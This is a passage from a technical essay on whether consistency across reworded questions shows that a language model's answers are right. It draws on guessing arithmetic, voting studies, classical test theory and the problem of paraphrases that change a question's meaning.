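The grades also make right answers look more fragile than wrong ones. On SimpleQA, the grade changed under at least one rewording for 60% of the questions GPT-4o originally got right, compared with 41% of the rest. The grade always changes when a right answer becomes wrong, but it can stay the same when one wrong answer replaces another. These rates therefore can't stand in for s_R and s_W, the chances that right and wrong answers stay the same.

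Results on SimpleQA and TruthfulQA allow a rough test of how often instability hides a right answer. GPT-4.1 failed to answer about 62% of SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording. Of these failures, 42.1% had conflicting grades, and in 20.4% the model answered at least one rewording correctly. So about half of the failures with conflicting grades included a right answer. That share was 40% for GPT-4o, 16% for GPT-3.5 and 10% for Qwen3-32B. In the remaining cases, the model alternated between a wrong answer and no answer. On TruthfulQA, the share was between 77% and 89% for all four models.

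All of these shares are too high as estimates for unstable answers in general, because the count leaves out questions where the model replaced one wrong answer with another. On SimpleQA, it would be a mistake to assume that a model usually knows the right answer when its answer is unstable, especially if the model is a weaker one.

### How guessing can look like knowledge

Faghih and colleagues treat one right answer as strong evidence that the model has the information, because someone guessing the capital of France would have thousands of cities to choose from. This reasoning holds for a blind guess, but a model that knows roughly when something happened has a few dozen years at most to choose from, and each rewording of the question gives it another chance to guess correctly.

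If a guess is right with probability p and the guesses are independent, the chance of being right at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model knows the answers to 300 of 1,000 questions and gives them under any wording. On the other 700, it guesses, with a 10% chance of being right each time. Its accuracy on the original wording will be about 37%. With ten wordings, it will get 65% of the guessed questions right at least once, so its accuracy will be about 76% on at least one wording and 30% on all wordings. The reliability gap is 46 points, although the model has no hidden knowledge.

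By the same formula, guessing could produce the SimpleQA results even if few guesses were right. If each question had eight rewordings, a 2.8% chance of guessing right on each would be enough for GPT-4.1 to find the right answer to 20.4% of the questions it had failed. A 2.8% chance is implausibly high for a blind guess at a person's name, but about right for a year when the model can narrow the date to a 35-year period. Real guesses are less independent than the formula assumes, since a model often repeats the same wrong answer, so guesses would have to be right somewhat more often to have the same effect.

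Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (*Beyond Pass@k*, 2025) raise this objection to a common measure of reasoning ability, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. On a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, a small model solved every problem at least once when given 8,192 attempts at each. They propose counting a problem as solved only if the model gets it right in at least a set share of its attempts.

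Most of the apparent hidden knowledge disappears if "correct" must be the most common grade across a question's rewordings. GPT-4.1 answered at least one rewording correctly for 20.4% of the SimpleQA questions it failed in their original wording, but "correct" was the most common grade for only 7.2%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 16.3% and 3.6%.

### Better evidence of stored answers

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses tests of stored knowledge that are harder to pass by guessing. A model "encodes" a fact if it can reproduce the fact when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. The model "knows" the fact only if it can also answer four questions about it without that text. Each test takes eight responses, and more than half of those that can be graded must be right.

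GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts, yet they couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them unless they reasoned before answering. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the tested models encoded but couldn't otherwise recall. This is good evidence that models store many answers they fail to give.

This result is weaker evidence about rewording because two of the four questions reverse the fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played its first gig. A model that fails only the reversed questions still counts as not knowing the fact, even if it answers every wording of the direct question correctly. The 25% to 33% therefore includes failures that would never come up in a paraphrase check.

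Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, started the model's response with the first token (a word or part of one) of the right answer and let the model continue. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers were at least two tokens long. A random first token made accuracy worse. The right token reveals part of the answer, so a correction doesn't prove that the model had stored it. But the models could solve most of the corrected questions by reasoning, without the hint, which makes stored knowledge the more likely explanation.

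The same experiments show why stored knowledge can be hard to use. When Sok and colleagues searched over possible first characters without using the right answer, accuracy barely improved, because the models ranked their own wrong beginnings above the right ones. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model's internal scores ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated attempts. A rewording might bring out such an answer, but the user would still need a way to choose it over the others.

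### Voting over rewordings

The simplest way to choose an answer is to take the most common one. In Faghih and colleagues' results for 13 models and four question sets, this majority vote was more accurate than the original answer in 8 of 52 cases, equally accurate in 5 and less accurate in 39. Most of the losses were small, and all were under 5 points. Faulty paraphrases may explain some of them, since on GSM8K the vote helped 7 of the 13 models when a second language model also had to approve the paraphrases.

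The vote was over grades, correct or incorrect, which makes it harder for the right answer to win than in a vote over the answers themselves. Suppose four of ten wordings produce the right answer and the other six each produce a different wrong one. "Incorrect" wins the vote over grades by six to four, but the right answer wins the vote over answers, with four votes to one for each rival. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) gives this as the reason voting works on maths problems, which have many possible wrong answers and usually very few right ones. By the same reasoning, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a vote over answers can succeed even if a model is right only 30% of the time. Such a vote fails when the wrong answers agree with each other.

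Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, took votes over the actual answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 400 questions from each of six benchmarks, reasoning step by step at a temperature of 0.75. Voting over two to six rewordings of each question, with the number of rewordings chosen on separate questions, gave these average results.

| What varied between the answers | Gain over one answer | Questions with disagreement |
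|---|---|---|
| Only the random sampling | 0.9 points | 22.8% |
| Sampling and spelling mistakes | 1.2 points | 37.8% |
| Sampling and wording | 1.8 points | 27.4% |

The vote over rewordings beat the vote over resampled answers on five of the six benchmarks. Still, resampling alone would have produced about half of the 1.8-point gain (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 2.7 points). Spelling mistakes caused the most disagreement but helped less than rewording, so a larger spread of answers doesn't by itself make a vote more accurate. Kozodoi and colleagues think spelling mistakes helped less because they can damage the question's meaning, which makes the new answers wrong more often.

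The gain shrank to 0.25 points, or one question in 400, for the strongest model they tried. They also warn that voting can amplify confident errors, because when most wordings produce the same wrong answer, the system gives that answer even if the original wording produced the right one. This may have happened to Mistral-7B in the experiments by Yang, Chen and Pitas, where the majority answer was much less accurate than the answer to the original wording.

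Earlier results were also mixed. *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing* (2023) found that combining predictions over reworded factual prompts helped some models and hurt others, though it improved calibration. Results on maths problems have been more favourable. *Paraphrase and Solve* (2024) divides a fixed number of samples among several paraphrases and takes the most common answer. *Self-Para-Consistency* (2024) answers each paraphrase once with randomness turned off, which takes fewer answers than resampling. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) weights each answer according to how much its paraphrase differs from the original, and this beat an ordinary majority vote by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five comparisons.

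A system can combine answers across paraphrases and still decline to give one. In *Post-Abstention* (2023), a model retries questions it had declined. One method averages the model's confidence in each candidate answer over several paraphrases and picks the candidate with the highest average. The system gives that answer only if the average passes the threshold for answering, so it can recover some correct answers without accepting the top candidate every time.

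### Answering after writing paraphrases

Faghih and colleagues also tried self-paraphrasing, in which the model writes several paraphrases of the question and then uses them all to give one answer, so no vote is needed. They tested seven models on part of SimpleQA and report that performance improved for six, because the share of correct answers rose. The change in wrong answers is much less favourable. All figures are percentages of the questions, before and after self-paraphrasing.

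| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0 → 5.8 | 39.2 → 54.0 | 56.7 → 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 3.7 → 10.8 | 95.3 → 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 → 1.1 | 2.4 → 21.8 | 97.2 → 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 |

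GPT-3.5's coverage, the share of questions it answered, rose from 49% to 81%. Its risk, the share of those answers that were wrong, rose from 81% to 85%. Correct answers rose by 3.1 percentage points and wrong ones by 28.7. The model mostly stopped declining to answer, even though it was prompted to say when it didn't know. Only about one in ten of the additional answers was right, which guessing could easily produce.

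For Qwen2.5-7B, risk rose from 83% to 95%. GPT-4.1 is the only clear success, with 2.4 points more correct answers and almost no increase in wrong ones. Faghih and colleagues count GPT-4o as the only model that didn't improve, because it gave fewer correct answers. But it also declined to answer more often, and its risk fell from 55% to 51%. A user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one might prefer GPT-4o's result to GPT-3.5's.

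Even when self-paraphrasing helps, the paraphrases may not be the reason. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the length of the original reasoning. Compared with answering without reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a corrected version of SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second set of factual questions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra length itself seems to have mattered, probably by giving the model more computation before it answered.

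Paraphrases also add text before the answer, and Faghih and colleagues compared self-paraphrasing only with the ordinary prompt. GPT-4.1 gained 2.4 points, well below what Gemini gained from meaningless filler, so we would need a comparison with filler of the same length to show that the new wordings helped GPT-4.1 retrieve anything.

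## What test designers' parallel forms say about rewording

The word "reliability" in Faghih and colleagues' reliability gap has an older and more exact meaning in educational testing. A pupil who takes two versions of an exam usually gets two different scores, and test designers have studied such differences for over a century. They distinguish reliability, how well repeated measurements agree, from validity, whether the measurements capture what the designer wants to know. If rewording a question is a reliability test, the designers' formulas give the number of rewordings a tester needs. But agreement across rewordings can't establish that an answer is right, because measurements can be reliable without being valid.

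### True scores and errors

Classical test theory begins with the equation

X = T + E

where X is the score a person gets, T is their true score and E is the error. Brennan (2004), in *Some Perspectives on Inconsistencies Among Measurement Models*, calls the model deceptively simple, because nobody can observe T or E. The theory defines T as the average score that the person would get over endless repetitions of the test, so E averages zero. It also assumes that errors are unrelated to true scores. The variance of X, which measures how widely people's scores spread, is then the variance of T plus the variance of E. Reliability is the share that comes from T. If the true scores in a class have a variance of 80 and the errors have a variance of 20, the reliability is 0.8.

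A true score in this sense can still be misleading. Brennan, following Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick's 1968 textbook, contrasts the "expected-value" definition above with a "platonic" one, in which the true score is the person's real level of knowledge. If a mistake in an exam's answer key loses the pupils who know the subject best a mark every time, that lost mark is part of T because it never varies. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, explain that bias can lower validity without lowering reliability. If the bias differs from person to person and the coefficient includes those differences, they count as true-score variance and raise reliability.

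### Why exams have parallel forms

Estimating a test's reliability takes at least two measurements of each person. In *The Theory of the Estimation of Test Reliability* (1937), Kuder and Richardson argued that giving the same test twice generally makes the estimate too high, because people remember material from the first attempt. Waiting longer between tests doesn't solve the problem, because some people learn more than others in the meantime.

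Designers therefore write a second form of the test with different items. Two forms are parallel in the strict sense if every person has the same true score on both and the errors have the same variance. If the errors on the two forms are also unrelated, the only thing that makes the scores rise and fall together is T. The covariance of the two forms is then the variance of T, and their correlation is

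variance of T / variance of X

which is the reliability. The designer can calculate it from observed scores without knowing anyone's true score.

Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* lists the conditions that the statistician Truman Kelley set for comparable tests in 1923. People should have enough practice beforehand, and the items should match pair by pair in difficulty and type. But the paired items should not be so alike in wording that people carry their answers over from memory. A set of paraphrases given to people would fail this last condition, because they would recognise the questions.

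### Treating questions as test-takers

An exam should separate strong pupils from weak ones. In a paraphrase check, questions take the place of pupils, and the check should separate those a model can answer from those it can't.

| Educational testing | Paraphrase check |
|---|---|
| Test-taker | Question |
| Test form | One wording of the question |
| Score | 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one |
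| True score | Share of all suitable wordings that the model gets right |
| Retest on the same form | Resampling one wording |

Two guides to using language models in psychological research, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), also compare repeated runs to retesting and reworded prompts to parallel forms. The first warns that retesting is still necessary at temperature zero. Rounding differences in the computation or an unannounced model update can change an answer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites an experiment in which accuracy at temperature zero had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points between runs.

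Memory is the most obvious difference between testing a model and testing a person. A model carries nothing over between separate calls, so a tester can ask the identical question a hundred times without the inflated agreement that Kuder and Richardson described. If the questions are all in one conversation, though, earlier answers can influence later ones.

The reason to reword a question instead of repeating it is that a retest keeps the wording the same. Brennan warns that if a condition is supposed to vary but the data contain only one instance of it, the reliability coefficient will probably be too high. Resampling the question about 3691 had this flaw because it used only one wording.

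Rewordings are also unlikely to be strictly parallel. Strictly parallel forms have equal true scores, so the model would have to be equally likely to answer correctly under every wording, and for 3691 it evidently wasn't. A looser definition treats the wordings as random draws from a large set of acceptable ones. Some wordings can then be harder than others, and the true score is the average over the whole set.

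Another assumption is that errors on different forms are unrelated. William Brown doubted this in 1910, when he criticised the work of the psychologist Charles Spearman. Spearman replied that if errors were linked, for instance because someone was ill during both tests, the investigator should design a better experiment. Answers to reworded questions can have linked errors if every rewording keeps the same misleading phrase. Those answers will then agree more than answers to a wider range of wordings would.

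The most serious difference is that an examiner sees the marks, while someone using a paraphrase check sees only the answers. When a model gives the same wrong answer to every rewording, the question has a true score of zero with no measurement error. An examiner would learn something useful about the pupil from that score, but without the marks, the question can look exactly like one with a true score of one.

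### How much each extra wording adds

Adding up the scores from several forms cancels some of the error. With k parallel forms, the true part of the total is k times as large, so its variance is k² times as large. The errors are unrelated, so their variances simply add up to k times the original. If r is the reliability of one form, the reliability of the total is

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Spearman and Brown apparently found it independently and published it in neighbouring articles in a 1910 issue of a psychology journal. For rewordings, r is the correlation between the marks under two wordings.

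| Correlation between two wordings | 1 wording | 2 wordings | 5 wordings | 10 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

With a correlation of 0.5, going from one wording to five raises reliability by 0.33, while going from five to ten adds only 0.08. Reaching a reliability of 0.95 would take 19 wordings. This may be why SAC3 gained little beyond five rewordings, although AUROC and reliability are different measures. The formula overestimates reliability when errors are linked, because ten similar paraphrases provide less new information than ten independent ones.

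For any r above zero, reliability approaches 1 as the number of wordings grows. Adding wordings makes the estimate of T more precise, where T is the share of wordings that the model gets right. If T is 10%, more rewordings will give a better estimate of that 10%, but they won't make the most common answer more accurate.

The correlation r also depends on which questions the tester includes. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives the example of a test with a reliability of 0.50 in one group of people. The same test should have a reliability of about 0.87 in a group whose scores have twice the standard deviation, because the errors stay the same size while the differences between people are larger.

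Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on every question and under every wording, independently each time. Two wordings of a question will then get the same mark about 90% of the time, but the reliability coefficient will be zero, because every question has the same true score and all the variation is error. A low coefficient therefore doesn't show that answers are unstable, and the share of matching answers can't substitute for the coefficient.

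### Why reliability limits validity without ensuring it

Test designers often judge validity by correlating scores with an outside criterion, such as later job performance. Reliability limits how high that correlation can be. If the error E is unrelated to the criterion, only the T part of a score can correlate with it. Even if T correlated perfectly with the criterion, the correlation between X and the criterion would be the standard deviation of T divided by that of X, which is the square root of the reliability.

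A reliability of 0.5 therefore allows a correlation of at most 0.71. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging over five wordings raises the reliability to 0.83 and the limit to 0.91. With ten wordings, the limit is 0.95. Revelle and Condon note in *Reliability* that low reliability limits a test's validity.

Reliability sets no corresponding minimum on a test's correlation with the criterion. Two careful measurements of an adult's height will agree almost perfectly, but height is a useless measure of arithmetic skill. The formula for reliability does not include the criterion, so the true score T can be unrelated to the criterion, or negatively related to it, even when reliability is 1. This is the test designers' version of the view that stability shows consistency and not truth.

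Improving reliability can still bring validity closer to its limit. Messing compared verdicts by AI judges with 4,676 human votes on which of two chatbot answers was better. When the judges scored the answers from 1 to 5, averaging over three judges and five prompts raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% with one judge to 72.5%. When the judges compared the answers directly, agreement rose from 68.3% to 69.6%. The averages covered different judges as well as different wordings, so the gains can't all be attributed to rewording. Messing also needed the human votes to know that averaging had brought the verdicts closer to human opinion.

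### A worked example with stable errors

In an invented example, a model answers eight questions, each in four wordings. A 1 marks a right answer.

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
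| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kuder and Richardson found a way to estimate reliability from a single table like this. Their best-known formula, the twentieth equation in their article, treats each column as a small test:

KR-20 = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σpq/σ²)

Here k is the number of wordings, p is the share of questions that the model gets right under a wording, and q is 1 − p. The sum runs over the wordings, and σ² is the variance of the totals. If right answers fell at random, the totals would have a variance of about Σpq and the coefficient would be near zero. As the variance rises above Σpq, the coefficient gets closer to 1.

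For questions 1 to 6, Σpq is 0.81 and σ² is 1.14, so KR-20 is 0.39. Adding questions 7 and 8, which the model always gets wrong, raises Σpq to 0.98, σ² to 2.36 and KR-20 to 0.78, while the share of right answers in the table falls from 71% to 53%. If the model had always got questions 7 and 8 right, KR-20 would have risen only to 0.53. Most of the other answers are right, so stable errors spread the totals further than stable right answers would.

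Swapping all the 1s and 0s also leaves the coefficient unchanged, because p and q trade places and the totals are just as spread out. For questions 1 to 6, this would cut accuracy from 71% to 29% and leave KR-20 at 0.39.

A KR-20 of 0.78 indicates that a question's total mark is a fairly good guide to how the model would do on four new wordings of the same question. That total can't be calculated from the answers alone, because it requires knowing which ones were marked correct.

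### Separating the sources of error

Classical test theory puts every source of disagreement into the error term, E. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, divides E into parts. Brennan describes the method as having two stages. A generalizability study measures how much variance comes from each source, such as the items or the people marking them. A decision study then uses those amounts to predict how reliable other designs would be, such as one with more items and fewer markers.

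In the table above, differences between questions account for about 47% of the estimated variance in single marks. The overall difference between wordings A to D accounts for none of it, because all four columns have nearly the same number of right answers. The remaining 53% combines the effect of a particular wording on a particular question with the randomness of sampling. To separate these, the tester would have to ask each wording several times.

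On an exam, every pupil sees the same form A, but "wording A" of a question about a bridge is unrelated to "wording A" of a question about a senator unless the same rule produced both. Without a shared rule, the tester should treat each wording as belonging only to its own question, and can't estimate an overall effect for each column. In this example, that changes the reliability only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.80.

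With w wordings of each question and s sampled answers to each wording, the coefficient for this arrangement is

V_question / (V_question + V_wording/w + V_sampling/(w·s))

where each V is the variance from one source. Suppose questions contribute 0.5 of the variance in single marks, wordings 0.3 and sampling 0.2, and the tester can afford ten answers per question.

| Design | Coefficient |
|---|---|
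| 1 wording, 10 answers | 0.61 |
| 2 wordings, 5 answers each | 0.75 |
| 5 wordings, 2 answers each | 0.86 |
| 10 wordings, 1 answer each | 0.91 |

Repeating a wording reduces only the sampling part, while adding a new wording reduces both parts. For a fixed number of answers, using more wordings is therefore at least as good as repeating the same ones, as long as the rewordings keep the meaning. The two approaches are equally good if wording has no effect.

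Resampling can mislead a tester who uses only one wording per question, because the wording variance looks like a difference between questions instead of error. With the same numbers, the reliability would appear to be (0.5 + 0.3)/(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.02), or 0.98. That figure is correct for repeats of the same wordings, but the coefficient for new wordings is only 0.61.

The investigator decides which differences count as error. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, treats variance between prompts as signal and variance between repeated runs and between models as error. That choice makes sense if the prompts ask for different things, but if they are rewordings of one request, the variance between them should count as error too.

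### What studies of language models have measured

In the most detailed of the recent variance studies, Messing gave three models 200 MMLU questions under four versions of the prompt and three temperatures, with eight repeats. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score. Differences between models, including which questions suited which model, accounted for about 17%. The prompt accounted for 2.7%, and average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across the four versions.

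These small percentages describe the uncertainty in an average over many questions, where most of the variation in single answers cancels out, so paraphrase checks may still have much to detect. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, random variation between repeats was large for individual items but contributed less than 0.5% to the variance of the average. The MMLU prompt versions also changed only the instructions, not the questions. Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves and found the same contrast between averages and individual answers.

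Messing also tested how best to use a fixed number of calls to estimate a model's average score. Repeating every call three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the calls for new questions and, once those ran out, new prompts. This fits the prediction that repeats are an inefficient use of calls, at least for average scores.

Sampling matters more when there is no single right answer. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that variation within one model accounted for 10% to 34% of the variance in creative output. A researcher who takes one sample per prompt could therefore mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt.

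Two other studies apply generalizability theory to educational tasks. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) examines the scores that people and language models gave to human exam-takers' answers in an advanced Chinese exam. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) comes closer to a paraphrase check, because it treats the item as the thing to measure and models and prompts as sources of error. It argues that the prompt contributes little variance compared with other sources. But its three types of prompt are different strategies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, rather than paraphrases of one question.

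Research on psychological questionnaires uses parallel forms most directly. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models standard tests of sexism, racism and moral values. Most models answered alternate forms of the tests about as consistently as people do. Changing the final punctuation mark had little effect, but many models changed their answers when the order of the options was reversed. The paper rates the tests' overall reliability as moderate. These questionnaires ask about attitudes and have no answer key, so agreement between forms can't be evidence that an answer is correct.

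The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes findings on reliability as mixed. Some models express consistent values across paraphrases and translations. But on tests of whether a model can work out what a character believes, small changes to the story often cause it to fail. Researchers have concluded that the models rely on fragile shortcuts, which casts doubt on whether the original test measured the ability at all, as well as on its reliability.

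### A judgement that the coefficient can't replace

Messing's MMLU experiment began with five versions of the prompt. The fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded this version because all versions must keep the same task and answer format. Including it and marking the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%, making the models look extremely sensitive to wording.

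Kelley had insisted on a similar condition in 1942, when he criticized Kuder and Richardson's formulas. As Traub recounts, he argued that nobody can speak of reliability without first believing that two or more measures of the same mental function exist. Likewise, agreement between a model's answers to reworded questions can count as reliability only after someone has decided that the rewordings mean the same thing.

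## Whether the reworded questions ask the same thing

A rewording can change the correct answer. If a problem about 8 days becomes one about 72 hours, the model should answer differently, because 8 days is 192 hours. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair as an example of a rewording that a check must reject. In a medical example from Sadanandan and Behzadan, "Is X present?" may become "Can you rule out X?", which reverses the correct answer.

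In both cases, a paraphrase check would flag the model even though its answers are correct. This unintended change of meaning is called paraphrase drift. If it is common enough, flags reflect faulty rewordings more than wrong answers.

### How a small drift rate adds up

Suppose each rewording has a probability d of changing what the question asks, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of m rewordings does so is 1 − (1 − d)^m. If d is 5%, about 40% of questions with ten rewordings would have at least one that asks something else (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40).

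The earlier hypothetical model, which got 800 of 1,000 questions right, illustrates how this affects a check that flags any disagreement. Suppose the model's stability figures hold for ten faithful rewordings, and that every rewording that changes the question's meaning also changes the answer.

| | No drift | 5% drift |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 80% | 48% |
| Risk | 10% | 10% |
| Right answers flagged | 80 | 369 |
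| Flag precision | 60% | 29% |
| Flag recall | 60% | 76% |

Drift multiplies s_R and s_W, the chances that right and wrong answers stay the same, by the same factor of about 0.6. Their ratio doesn't change, so the stable answers are just as accurate, but there are fewer of them. Drift is a much bigger problem for someone who treats a flag as evidence of an error, or who wants to measure how unstable a model is, than for a user who only wants to know which answers to trust.

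If the check tolerates one disagreement in ten, drift alone triggers it on only about 9% of questions. Drift also affects fewer questions if it is concentrated in a few that are hard to rephrase. If a tenth of the questions drift half the time and the rest never do, the average drift rate is still 5%, but only about 10% of questions are affected. Tolerating one disagreement would hardly help with those.

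### Ways of making the rewordings

People can write the rewordings by hand, as they did for Rabinovich and colleagues. This is practical for a fixed set of research questions, but not for a check that has to work on any question a user asks.

Rewording questions by fixed rules takes little effort and rarely changes their meaning, because the rules alter so little of the text. Zhao and colleagues checked samples of their own rewordings by hand and found that reordering the options of a multiple-choice question preserved the meaning every time, while replacing people's names in arithmetic problems preserved it 99% of the time. In the exceptions, people's names clashed with animals' names.

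In *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 reword each question once under each of four rules: use synonyms, change word forms, restructure the sentence, or change the conjunction. Their instructions included an example of each rule, but the conjunction example changes the question's meaning. It turns "Did you want to go to the store, but were you too busy?" into a question that begins "Although you were busy", which assumes the person was busy when the original asks whether they were.

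The model under test can also write the rewordings. Zhao and colleagues checked rewordings of factual questions by hand and found that 95% of those by ChatGPT and GPT-4 kept the meaning, as did 93% of those by Vicuna-13B and Llama 2. The failure rates of 5% and 7% are close to the 5% drift rate in the calculation above. But five failures in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 11%. With ten rewordings per question, about 20% to 70% of questions could have at least one rewording that changes the meaning.

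For large question sets, a separate model usually writes the paraphrases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* describes automatic paraphrasing of 53,966 benchmark questions. The model refused to paraphrase only 31 of them, typically because of explicit language.

Automatic rewordings can also fail without drifting. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 400 machine-written paraphrases. Drift was rare, at least when judged by comparing the numbers in each pair of questions, but six paraphrases stopped mid-sentence and eight maths questions had rewordings identical to the original. Those eight got perfect consistency scores under every prompt, but the scores are not evidence about the model because the wording never changed.

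*Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a paraphraser trained to find equivalent wordings that make a model answer wrongly. Its training used one small model and one set of questions, yet its rewordings also turned correct answers into wrong ones for larger models and on other question sets. This suggests that a faithful rewording can make a correct answer wrong. But the paraphraser was rewarded for causing wrong answers, so it could also gain from changes in meaning that the equivalence check missed, and the result depends heavily on that check. The result also doesn't show how often an ordinary rewording would have the same effect.

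### Ways of checking them

The simplest check is to ask a language model whether two questions mean the same thing, as Zhao and colleagues did. Thakur and colleagues instead gave a validator model the right answer and had it judge whether a reader who saw only the reworded question would reach that answer. This test requires an answer key, so it works for research but not for a user with a new question.

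An example in their paper shows why the validator matters. A maths problem gives the thicknesses of four books and asks for the total. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, answered the original and three rewordings correctly. The fourth rewording turned the problem into a series of questions, and Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information. The paper prints only part of this rewording, and that part contains no measurements. If the full version left them out too, Phi-4 was right and the validator should have rejected the rewording.

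Even a low rate of such faults could greatly affect these results. Phi-4 got 93.4% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems right in their original wording, but only 38.2% right in every wording. Problems across the three benchmarks had an average of about 20 rewordings each. If the GSM8K problems had that many, independent faults in about 4.4% of rewordings would be enough to produce the whole drop.

Thakur and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the models that generated, validated and graded the rewordings. With other models, the share of problems where at least one rewording turned a right answer wrong fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%, but the ranking of the tested models by fragility barely changed. They didn't compare the validator's decisions with human judgement. The tested models largely agreed on which kinds of rewording turned the most right answers wrong, as they would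 if those rewordings were faulty. But the most damaging kinds included addressing the problem to an artist or a chef and reordering paragraphs. Neither should alter the content, so faulty rewordings probably aren't the only reason right answers turned wrong.

For maths problems, a program can compare the numbers in the original and reworded questions. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), the paraphrasing model tries again until the new version contains exactly the same numbers as the original. This would catch the change from 8 days to 72 hours, but it would also reject a harmless change from "30 minutes" to "half an hour" and miss a change from "5 mm thinner" to "5 mm thicker".

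Another method checks for entailment between the original and the rewording. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The bridge opened in May 1912" entails "The bridge opened in 1912", but the second doesn't entail the first. Checking only that the original entails the rewording would therefore miss a dropped detail, while checking both directions should catch it. The method is hard to apply to questions, because a question is neither true nor false.

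Limits on word overlap remove near copies, but they can't detect changes in meaning. Dixon (2026) points out in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* that a long paraphrase may preserve the meaning while a single negation reverses it.

### One pipeline from start to finish

Faghih and colleagues combined several of these methods in the pipeline behind their results on 13 models.

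1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites the question, following either a structural tip, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as formal or casual.
2. A filter counts the words that the two versions share and divides by the length of the shorter one. It keeps only rewordings with an overlap below 0.8.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the two questions have the same intent and assumptions and could replace each other. A separate entailment model must also give a score of at least 0.75 in both directions.

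The overlap limit is stricter than it sounds for short questions. "Is the number 3691 prime?" shares four of its five words with "Is 3691 a prime number?", an overlap of exactly 0.8, so the filter would discard it. In the SAC3 example, a very similar rewording changed the model's answer.

Five people then judged whether about 1,250 pairs of questions "ask the exact same thing". Their judgements agreed with the pipeline's on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K.

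If all the disagreements on GSM8K were over drifted rewordings that the pipeline had kept, the drift rate would be 7.6%. With an average of 8.4 rewordings per question, about 49% of questions would have at least one drifted version if each rewording drifted independently. But GPT-4.1 had conflicting grades, from any cause, on only 15% of GSM8K questions. Either the drift was concentrated in a few questions, or most of the changes that people objected to didn't affect the answer.

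Faghih and colleagues also repeated the GSM8K test with a second model judge, keeping only rewordings that both judges accepted. The table shows how often a model's grade on the original wording differed from its most common grade across the wordings.

| Model | GPT-4.1-mini alone | With GPT-5.4-mini | With GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12.7% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.7% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
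| Qwen3-32B | 4.1% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
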